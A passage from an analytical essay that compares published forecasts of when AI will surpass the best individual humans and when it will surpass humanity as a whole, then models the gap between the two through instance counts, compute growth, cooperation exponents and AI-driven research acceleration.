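Both forecast dates moved later. The date for the higher bar was five years away in 2024 and still five years away 21 months later. The gap between the two dates grew from a little over three years to about four.

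In the same month as the Davos interview, Musk said on a podcast that he was "confident" AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. Fortune reports that he also expected AI to improve about tenfold a year, which would make it 10,000 times better in four years. If intelligence could simply be added up, and all the world's AI equaled about 800,000 people when it passed the lower bar, it would equal 8 billion people four years later. A large AI company could plausibly run 800,000 copies of its best model, so Musk's two dates are at least consistent with each other.

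It would be hard to justify giving Musk's dates much weight, though. Morris points out that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially when they concern products he is trying to sell, and in 2024 he was raising money for his AI company, xAI. He had earlier expected full AGI only in 2029, so he brought his date for the lower bar forward by about four years and then pushed it back by one. In June 2026 he predicted that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future", which doesn't give a new date for either bar.

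### What Kurzweil expects in 2045

Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, according to the AI Futures Project. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. People often take 2045 as his date for AI overtaking humanity as a whole, which is a much weaker claim.

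Kurzweil calculated the billion from computing power. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as many calculations per second as all human brains perform together. He assumed the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.

Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap therefore includes an enormous margin over humanity's total. In the same book, he expected the computing power produced each year to roughly equal the capacity of all living human brains by the early 2030s. If the higher bar is to match humanity's total, his gap shrinks to a few years, much like Musk's. Kurzweil didn't think matching the total would be profound enough to count as the Singularity, his name for the transformation he expects in 2045.

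By 2024 he was instead describing 2045 as the date by which people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI. Under that description, there is no date when machines surpass humanity, because the two are no longer separate.

The AI Futures Project thinks that early forecasts based on the brain's computing power, including Kurzweil's, have held up surprisingly well. That is some reason to trust his method for the lower date, 2029, but it is much weaker evidence about 2045. Computing power also doesn't measure how well a billion brains' worth of machines would work together.

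Moravec used a similar method, but his first date was less accurate. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040 and expected machines to far surpass humans by 2050. He didn't specify whether they would surpass individuals or humanity as a whole, so the ten-year gap could apply to either.

### Altman's data centres

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world might be only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence. If so, he added, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028.

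The two dates are less than a year apart, but it isn't clear which bar is higher. "Intellectual capacity" could mean the amount of thinking that machines can do, in which case eight billion instances of average human ability would pass the data-centre bar without being superintelligent on most definitions. Data centres could then overtake humanity's capacity before any single system outperforms the best experts.

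Altman hedged both halves of the forecast and didn't say how to measure intellectual capacity, so it would be hard to show at the end of 2028 that he was wrong. He also runs a company that needs investors to pay for data centres, so his statement is better evidence of how OpenAI thinks about its business than of how far apart the two bars are. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a slightly firmer earlier forecast, from late 2025, when Altman said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things "that we ourselves cannot do". He gave only one date, and "we ourselves" could mean individual people or humanity as a whole.

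### From automated coding to ASI

The AI Futures Project publishes much more detailed forecasts than Musk or Altman. Its forecasters estimate the time from an automated coder, which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, to ASI. Each forecaster chooses values for the uncertain inputs to their model, runs many simulations, and adjusts the result for whatever he thinks the model leaves out.

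| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| Less than 3 years | 43 percent | 60 percent |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

The percentages come from the model's December 2025 announcement. The medians come from a reader who talked to two of the project's members for about an hour and reported them in a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement on a discussion site. These medians look right, because a 43 percent chance of less than three years puts the model's median above three years, and Lifland's own percentages put his median between one and three years. The same reader gave 1.5 years as Kokotajlo's median.

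None of this measures the effect of changing the baseline from individuals to humanity. ASI in this model must exceed the best individual humans by twice their lead over the median professional, but it never has to outperform a group of them. The gap also includes the time an AI needs to get from coding to virtually all other cognitive work. The time from TED-AI, which only matches the top experts, to ASI would better isolate the margin.

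Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading gap. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median for TED-AI as January 2035, two and a half years later. That gap is longer than his two-year median for the time from the automated coder to ASI, even though ASI cannot come before TED-AI.

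Both figures can be right. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | Automated coder | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Middling | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| Late | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |

The median dates are 2032 and 2037, five years apart, but the median gap is only two years. Subtracting one published median from another is therefore slightly different from estimating the gap directly.

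Lifland's forecast depends on his personal judgement at least as much as on the model. He dates the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the model does and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, which shortens the gap between them by about three years. He expects faster progress between the two mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts twice since January 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. But it also corrected its model to include the time companies need to train a new AI before they benefit from better software, which made very short gaps less likely.

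For the August update, the third author, Brendan Halstead, published his own adjustments to the time between the automated coder and TED-AI. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays. He also capped the gap at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, because faster chip production would make a very long gap unlikely. These limits are sensible guesses, but they largely determine how often the gap is very short or very long.

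Since August, when giving dates, the authors have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If a government paused AI development after the automated coder arrived, the real gap could be much longer than any of these figures.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the model. Its developers say that only some of its inputs rest on data, and that the step from AI research to general ability is "very rough". Kokotajlo trusts its date for the automated coder more than its estimates of the time between milestones. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warned that a single input could move that date from 2028 to 2049. In August the model's developers reduced their reliance on that input by adding two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. When the reader who reported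 the medians changed the same kind of input slightly, the time from automated coder to ASI rose from 2.7 years to more than four.

The authors also revise their dates by more than the gap they are trying to estimate. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2035, a shift twice as long as his median for the time from automated coder to ASI. Still, this is the best of the paired forecasts, because its authors define both bars, give probabilities instead of a single date, and keep a public record of their revisions.

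### Older estimates of the gap

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that a machine would match a typical human in most professions by 2040. If the chance of moving on from there to superintelligence is the same every year, the experts' median of 75 percent within thirty years implies that the chance within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - 0.25^{t/30}$$

This gives 9 percent for two years, close to the experts' 10 percent, and 50 percent for fifteen years. So a gap of about fifteen years reasonably summarizes their answers.

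Only 31 percent of the people invited took part, and many of them had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI. The most-cited AI researchers in the survey expected a slower transition, with a 50 percent chance within thirty years. The survey is useful mainly as a record of opinion before modern language models.

A decade later, Tom Davidson estimated for Open Philanthropy how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his model's median was three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. "Significantly" is about as vague as "greatly", so this last estimate is hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's figures.

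Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects forecasts of how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, an AI must do every task, including physical ones such as professional sport, at least as well as the best human in that field. The forecasts therefore cover the time until AI matches the best individuals, and can't show how much later it will outperform a group.

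### How far apart are the bars?

| Forecast | Lower bar | Higher bar | Gap | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | Any one human | All of humanity | 3 to 5 years | Baseline |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Most of the world's intellectual capacity | Less than a year | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | ASI | 1.5 years | Tasks and margin |
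| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | ASI | 2 years (model: 5) | Tasks and margin |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Significantly superhuman AI | Up to a year | Margin |
| Müller and Bostrom's experts, 2012–2013 | Typical human | Far better than every human | About 15 years | Typical human to best individual, and margin |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human level | A billion times all human intelligence | 16 years | Baseline and margin |
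| Moravec, 1999 | Human level | Far above human level | 10 years | Margin, perhaps baseline |

The two dates are at least ten years apart in forecasts made before modern language models and at most five years apart in later ones. Later forecasters may give more weight to the idea that AI will speed up AI research. But the bars are defined so differently from row to row that the definitions could also explain the change.

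Wording alone can shift forecasts by more than any gap in the table. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two bars sound nearly the same, since a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the dates are 69 years apart. When answers depend this much on phrasing, a difference of two or three years between bars could easily be noise.

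Musk is the only forecaster in the table who clearly changes the comparison from one human to all of humanity without also adding a huge margin. The direct evidence on how much later AI would surpass all of humanity therefore comes from a few of his interviews, and in each he said it was five years away. None of these forecasters gives a date for AI outperforming a large organisation of experts.

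## What decides how much later the higher bar is passed?

Most published pairs of dates for the two bars come with no explanation of the gap between them, but a simple model can show what the gap depends on. Suppose AI first matches human experts when companies are running a certain number of instances, and that number then grows at a steady rate. The gap is the time until those instances together do as much as a chosen group of people.

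### One instance against one person

If λ is the parallelisation exponent, $N$ equally able people produce $N^{\lambda}$ times as much as one person. If each AI instance does $q$ times as much as a person, $N$ instances produce

$$Y = q \times N^{\lambda}$$

The number $q$ covers speed as well as quality. An instance that does exactly what a person would do, but ten times as fast, has a $q$ of 10 on work that needs only thinking.

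A group of $H$ people produces $H^{\lambda}$, and the instances match it when

$$N = H q^{-1/\lambda}$$

If $q$ is 1, AI needs one instance per person whatever the value of λ, because crowding reduces both groups' output equally. If $q$ is 10 and λ is 0.5, AI needs one instance per hundred people, because with that λ a group has to grow a hundredfold to do ten times the work.

If AI starts with $N_0$ instances and their number grows $g$-fold every year, the wait in years is

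$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(H/N_0) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\log_{10} q}{\log_{10} g}$$

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers that grows to outnumber the roughly ten million human researchers and then all 8 billion people. The starting number is only an illustration. The waits below assume the population grows tenfold a year.

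| Humans to match | $q$ = 1 | $q$ = 10, λ = 0.75 | $q$ = 10, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 4.9 years | 3.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 million researchers | 2 years | 8 months | None |

Counting only researchers instead of everyone alive shortens the wait by 2.9 years when $q$ is 1. Making each instance ten times as productive shortens it by 2 years if λ is 0.5 and by 1.3 years if λ is 0.75. The definition of "humanity" therefore affects the date at least as much as a large improvement in AI does, and two forecasters who agree on everything about AI could still differ by almost three years because they define "humanity" differently.

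The two waits may be closer than that in practice, because $q$ depends on which humans the instance is compared with. Giving an expert-level instance a $q$ of 1 against 8 billion people assumes that everyone on Earth, including children, is as productive as an expert. If an expert does ten times as much as the average person, the same instance has a $q$ of 10 against humanity and 1 against researchers. With λ at 0.5, the waits are 2.9 years and 2 years.

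DeepMind's hypothetical organisation of 30,000 experts is smaller than the starting population of AI instances, so in this model AI outperforms it on the first day. Anyone who expects AI instances to cooperate as well as those experts should probably give the same date for passing the best-individual and organisation baselines.

The wait also depends on the starting number of copies. With Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million, the wait to match 8 billion people is only 1.4 years, even if $q$ is 1.

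Humanity may also become more capable during the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, which would delay the two-year crossing by about two weeks. If better tools doubled what each person gets done, $q$ would halve, and the wait would be about seven months longer with λ at 0.5.

### How fast can the number of instances grow?

The tenfold growth rate is Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective compute. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, hardware spending 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten.

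MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power for running models by a tenfold increase in efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year. Their efficiency figure relies partly on the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, from late 2022, which fell about 500-fold in under three years. But Genewein and colleagues point out that prices also fall because companies compete and find better ways to serve their customers. They estimate that the algorithms for running a model improve about threefold a year, so 25-fold growth looks too fast for a central estimate.

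| Growth in instances per year | Assumption | Wait to match 8 billion people | Wait to match 10 million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | Current trends, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | All growth in effective compute goes into more instances | 4.9 years | 2 years |
| 5-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| 4-fold | Spending on hardware stops growing | 8.1 years | 3.3 years |

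The table keeps $q$ at 1. The last row uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall by a factor of at least four each year even without more investment.

The number of instances will probably grow more slowly than effective compute, because research and larger models will use some of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues give cyber-defence as an example of work that may need the larger models, because defenders can't rely on a weaker model if attackers use the strongest one available.

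Larger models don't necessarily lengthen the wait, though. If λ is 0.5, doubling the quality of each instance adds as much output as running four times as many instances. A company would then get more total output from a model that is twice as good, as long as each copy needs less than four times the computing power. (If λ is 0.75, the limit is about 2.5 times.) Running fewer instances delays the higher bar only if the extra computing power for each one improves quality too little to make up for the smaller number.

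### Money, energy and experiments

If hardware spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about six times its starting level after two years and about 90 times after 4.9 years. Matching all the world's researchers therefore requires much less new investment than matching everyone alive. Genewein and colleagues list energy, chips, rare earths and data centre sites among the resources that could run short. Moving data between chips could also become the limit, and adding processors would then help less and less.

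They mention two main ways around these shortages. AI companies could pay for more hardware with what their systems earn, and better algorithms could reduce the energy each instance needs. It seems plausible that these measures would be enough for a sixfold rise in spending, but much less certain for a 90-fold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade. Growth is more likely to reach such limits during a long gap between the bars than during a short one.

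The need to run experiments could also slow AI progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their main model, labour replaces it well, so a large increase in AI labour could speed up research even if computing power were scarce. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, they found that labour could hardly replace computing power at all, so extra AI researchers would be of little use without more computers for their experiments. The data on research computing and wages were limited, so neither result is firm.

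Lifland suggests in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement that companies with a huge supply of AI labour could choose research that depends less on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of working years designing the rest. As a precaution, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that technological progress would need ten times as much thinking as it would without such obstacles. If that applied only to AI, it would need ten times as many instances to match people, which would add a year to the wait if the number of instances grew tenfold each year.

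But slow experiments hold people back as well, so AI doesn't need billions of instances to match humanity on a ten-year drug trial. A bottleneck in the task limits how far ahead AI can get, while a bottleneck in AI development delays when AI catches up, because it slows the growth of both $q$ and $N$.

The same distinction applies to steps that must happen in order. On the project where these steps make up 5 percent of the work, 100,000 people already work at almost the maximum speed, so 100,000 instances that were 1 percent faster than people at every step would beat all of humanity from the first day. Such steps lengthen the gap mainly when they slow down AI itself, as when a better chip has to be manufactured before anyone can run more instances on it.

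### If instances cooperate worse than people

So far, λ has been the same for people and machines. If it is $\lambda_H$ for people and $\lambda_A$ for AI, the number of instances needed is

$$N = \left(\frac{H^{\lambda_H}}{q}\right)^{1/\lambda_A}$$

With $q$ at 1 and $\lambda_H$ at 0.5, lowering $\lambda_A$ to 0.4 lengthens the wait to match 8 billion people from 4.9 to 7.4 years, and the organisation of 30,000 experts stays ahead for about seven months. Raising $\lambda_A$ to 0.6 shortens the wait to 3.3 years. A difference of 0.1 in $\lambda_A$, which measures how well instances cooperate, can therefore matter more than a tenfold difference in how good each instance is.

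The value of λ could be higher or lower for groups of AI instances than for groups of people, since instances may be easier to organise but less varied. Genewein and colleagues add that coordination gets harder as a group grows, and that one agent can persuade others of something false, which then spreads through the group. On the other hand, instances can exchange far more information than people can. Researchers have started to measure how the output of AI groups grows with their size, but λ is hard to estimate even for people, whose organisations have existed for centuries.

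### AI that improves AI

The most discussed reason for a short gap is that AI could speed up its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a loop in which AI does research that improves AI software, and the better software then does more research. For progress to keep accelerating without more hardware, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. They think there is a roughly even chance of this.

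*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar figure with a different model. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power. Improving efficiency is like adding AI researchers, so it corresponds roughly to growth in $N$ on fixed hardware.

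AI's efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating while computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power must be spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, meaning how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both returns must exceed 1.

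| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of this differ by a factor of about ten. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest. The growth of $N$, which the simple model takes as given, is therefore one of the least certain quantities in the argument.

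In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a loop is already sustaining itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents arrived is about 9 percent, so the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, which is about where present trends lead rather than whether acceleration has begun.

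Acceleration would shorten the wait for the higher baseline much more than the wait for the lower one. Suppose the first tenfold increase in instances takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The two-year wait to match the world's researchers shrinks only to 1.8 years, but the 4.9-year wait to match everyone shrinks to 3.3. If each tenfold increase takes 20 percent longer instead, the waits are 2.2 and 7.2 years.

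### Copying and shared learning

Maintaining Moore's law took an 18-fold increase in researchers over about half a century. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many instances of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. Training that many people would take years.

The number of instances can therefore jump instead of growing steadily. A company that used a twentieth of its computers to run AI researchers could switch the rest to that job and gain more than a year's growth in a day. It would have to stop serving customers and training new models, so it probably couldn't keep this up for long. The new instances would also have to share the existing laboratories and experimental equipment.

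Engineers can also use one AI instance's experience to train the rest, so each lesson could raise $q$ for the whole population. With λ at 0.5, a 10 percent rise in $q$ has the same effect as 21 percent more instances.

Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a recording of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach an agent how to make its own. Getting models to keep learning after training is also unsolved. Instances that learn the same lessons may make the same mistakes, so sharing lessons could raise $q$ while lowering $\lambda_A$. Sharing still looks like a clear advantage on tasks where anyone can check the answer, because a shared mistake is easier to catch there.

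### Could AI pass the higher bar first?

The simple model assumes that enough instances can do anything a better worker could. Tadepalli objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because some problems need a skill that none of the students has.

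In Tadepalli's own model, extra work on one research task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and people do the rest, then even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

$$\bar{R} = L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $L$ is what the human researchers would produce without AI, and $\sigma$, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, and AI that can do 90 percent raises it at most about 370-fold. If nobody did the remaining tasks, output would be zero however many AI instances were running.

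A missing skill is much less of an obstacle to passing humanity's total output, because fields don't all depend on one another. Suppose the world's mental work consisted of 100 equally large fields, and AI did twice as much as humanity in 99 of them but couldn't do the last one at all. It would do 1.98 times as much work as humanity, even though every professional in the last field would outperform it there. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't hold back the rest.

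AI could then pass the two bars in reverse order. If it took 4.9 years to overtake humanity's total output and six years to master the last field, it would pass the all-of-humanity bar about a year before the best-individual bar.

Uneven progress makes a long delay plausible. Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI might rapidly get better at the narrow skills used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In Tadepalli's model, research can accelerate without limit even though AI never learns to do every research task. But the estimates in the same paper are evidence against a long delay, since efficiency improved more slowly than capability in 80 percent of the simulations. This is only weak evidence about fields such as comedy or diplomacy, because the capability estimate comes from tests of software and research tasks.

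Falling short in a single field may not matter if a definition requires AI to be better at only "virtually all" tasks. TED-AI, for example, has to be able to automate only 95 percent of remote jobs. The higher bar is more likely to be passed first if the AI lacks a skill that matters in many fields, as learning on the job over several months would.

The delay also depends on what counts as one AI. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that individual systems will stop improving near human level. If they do, no single instance would beat the best human, but a large group might.

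On the best-effort reading, if both baselines cover the same tasks and allow the same time, AI cannot surpass humanity as a whole before it surpasses the best individual, because humanity can assign its best person to each task. The total-work and contest readings allow that order, so if Musk meant total work, the two events he predicted in 2024 could happen in either order.
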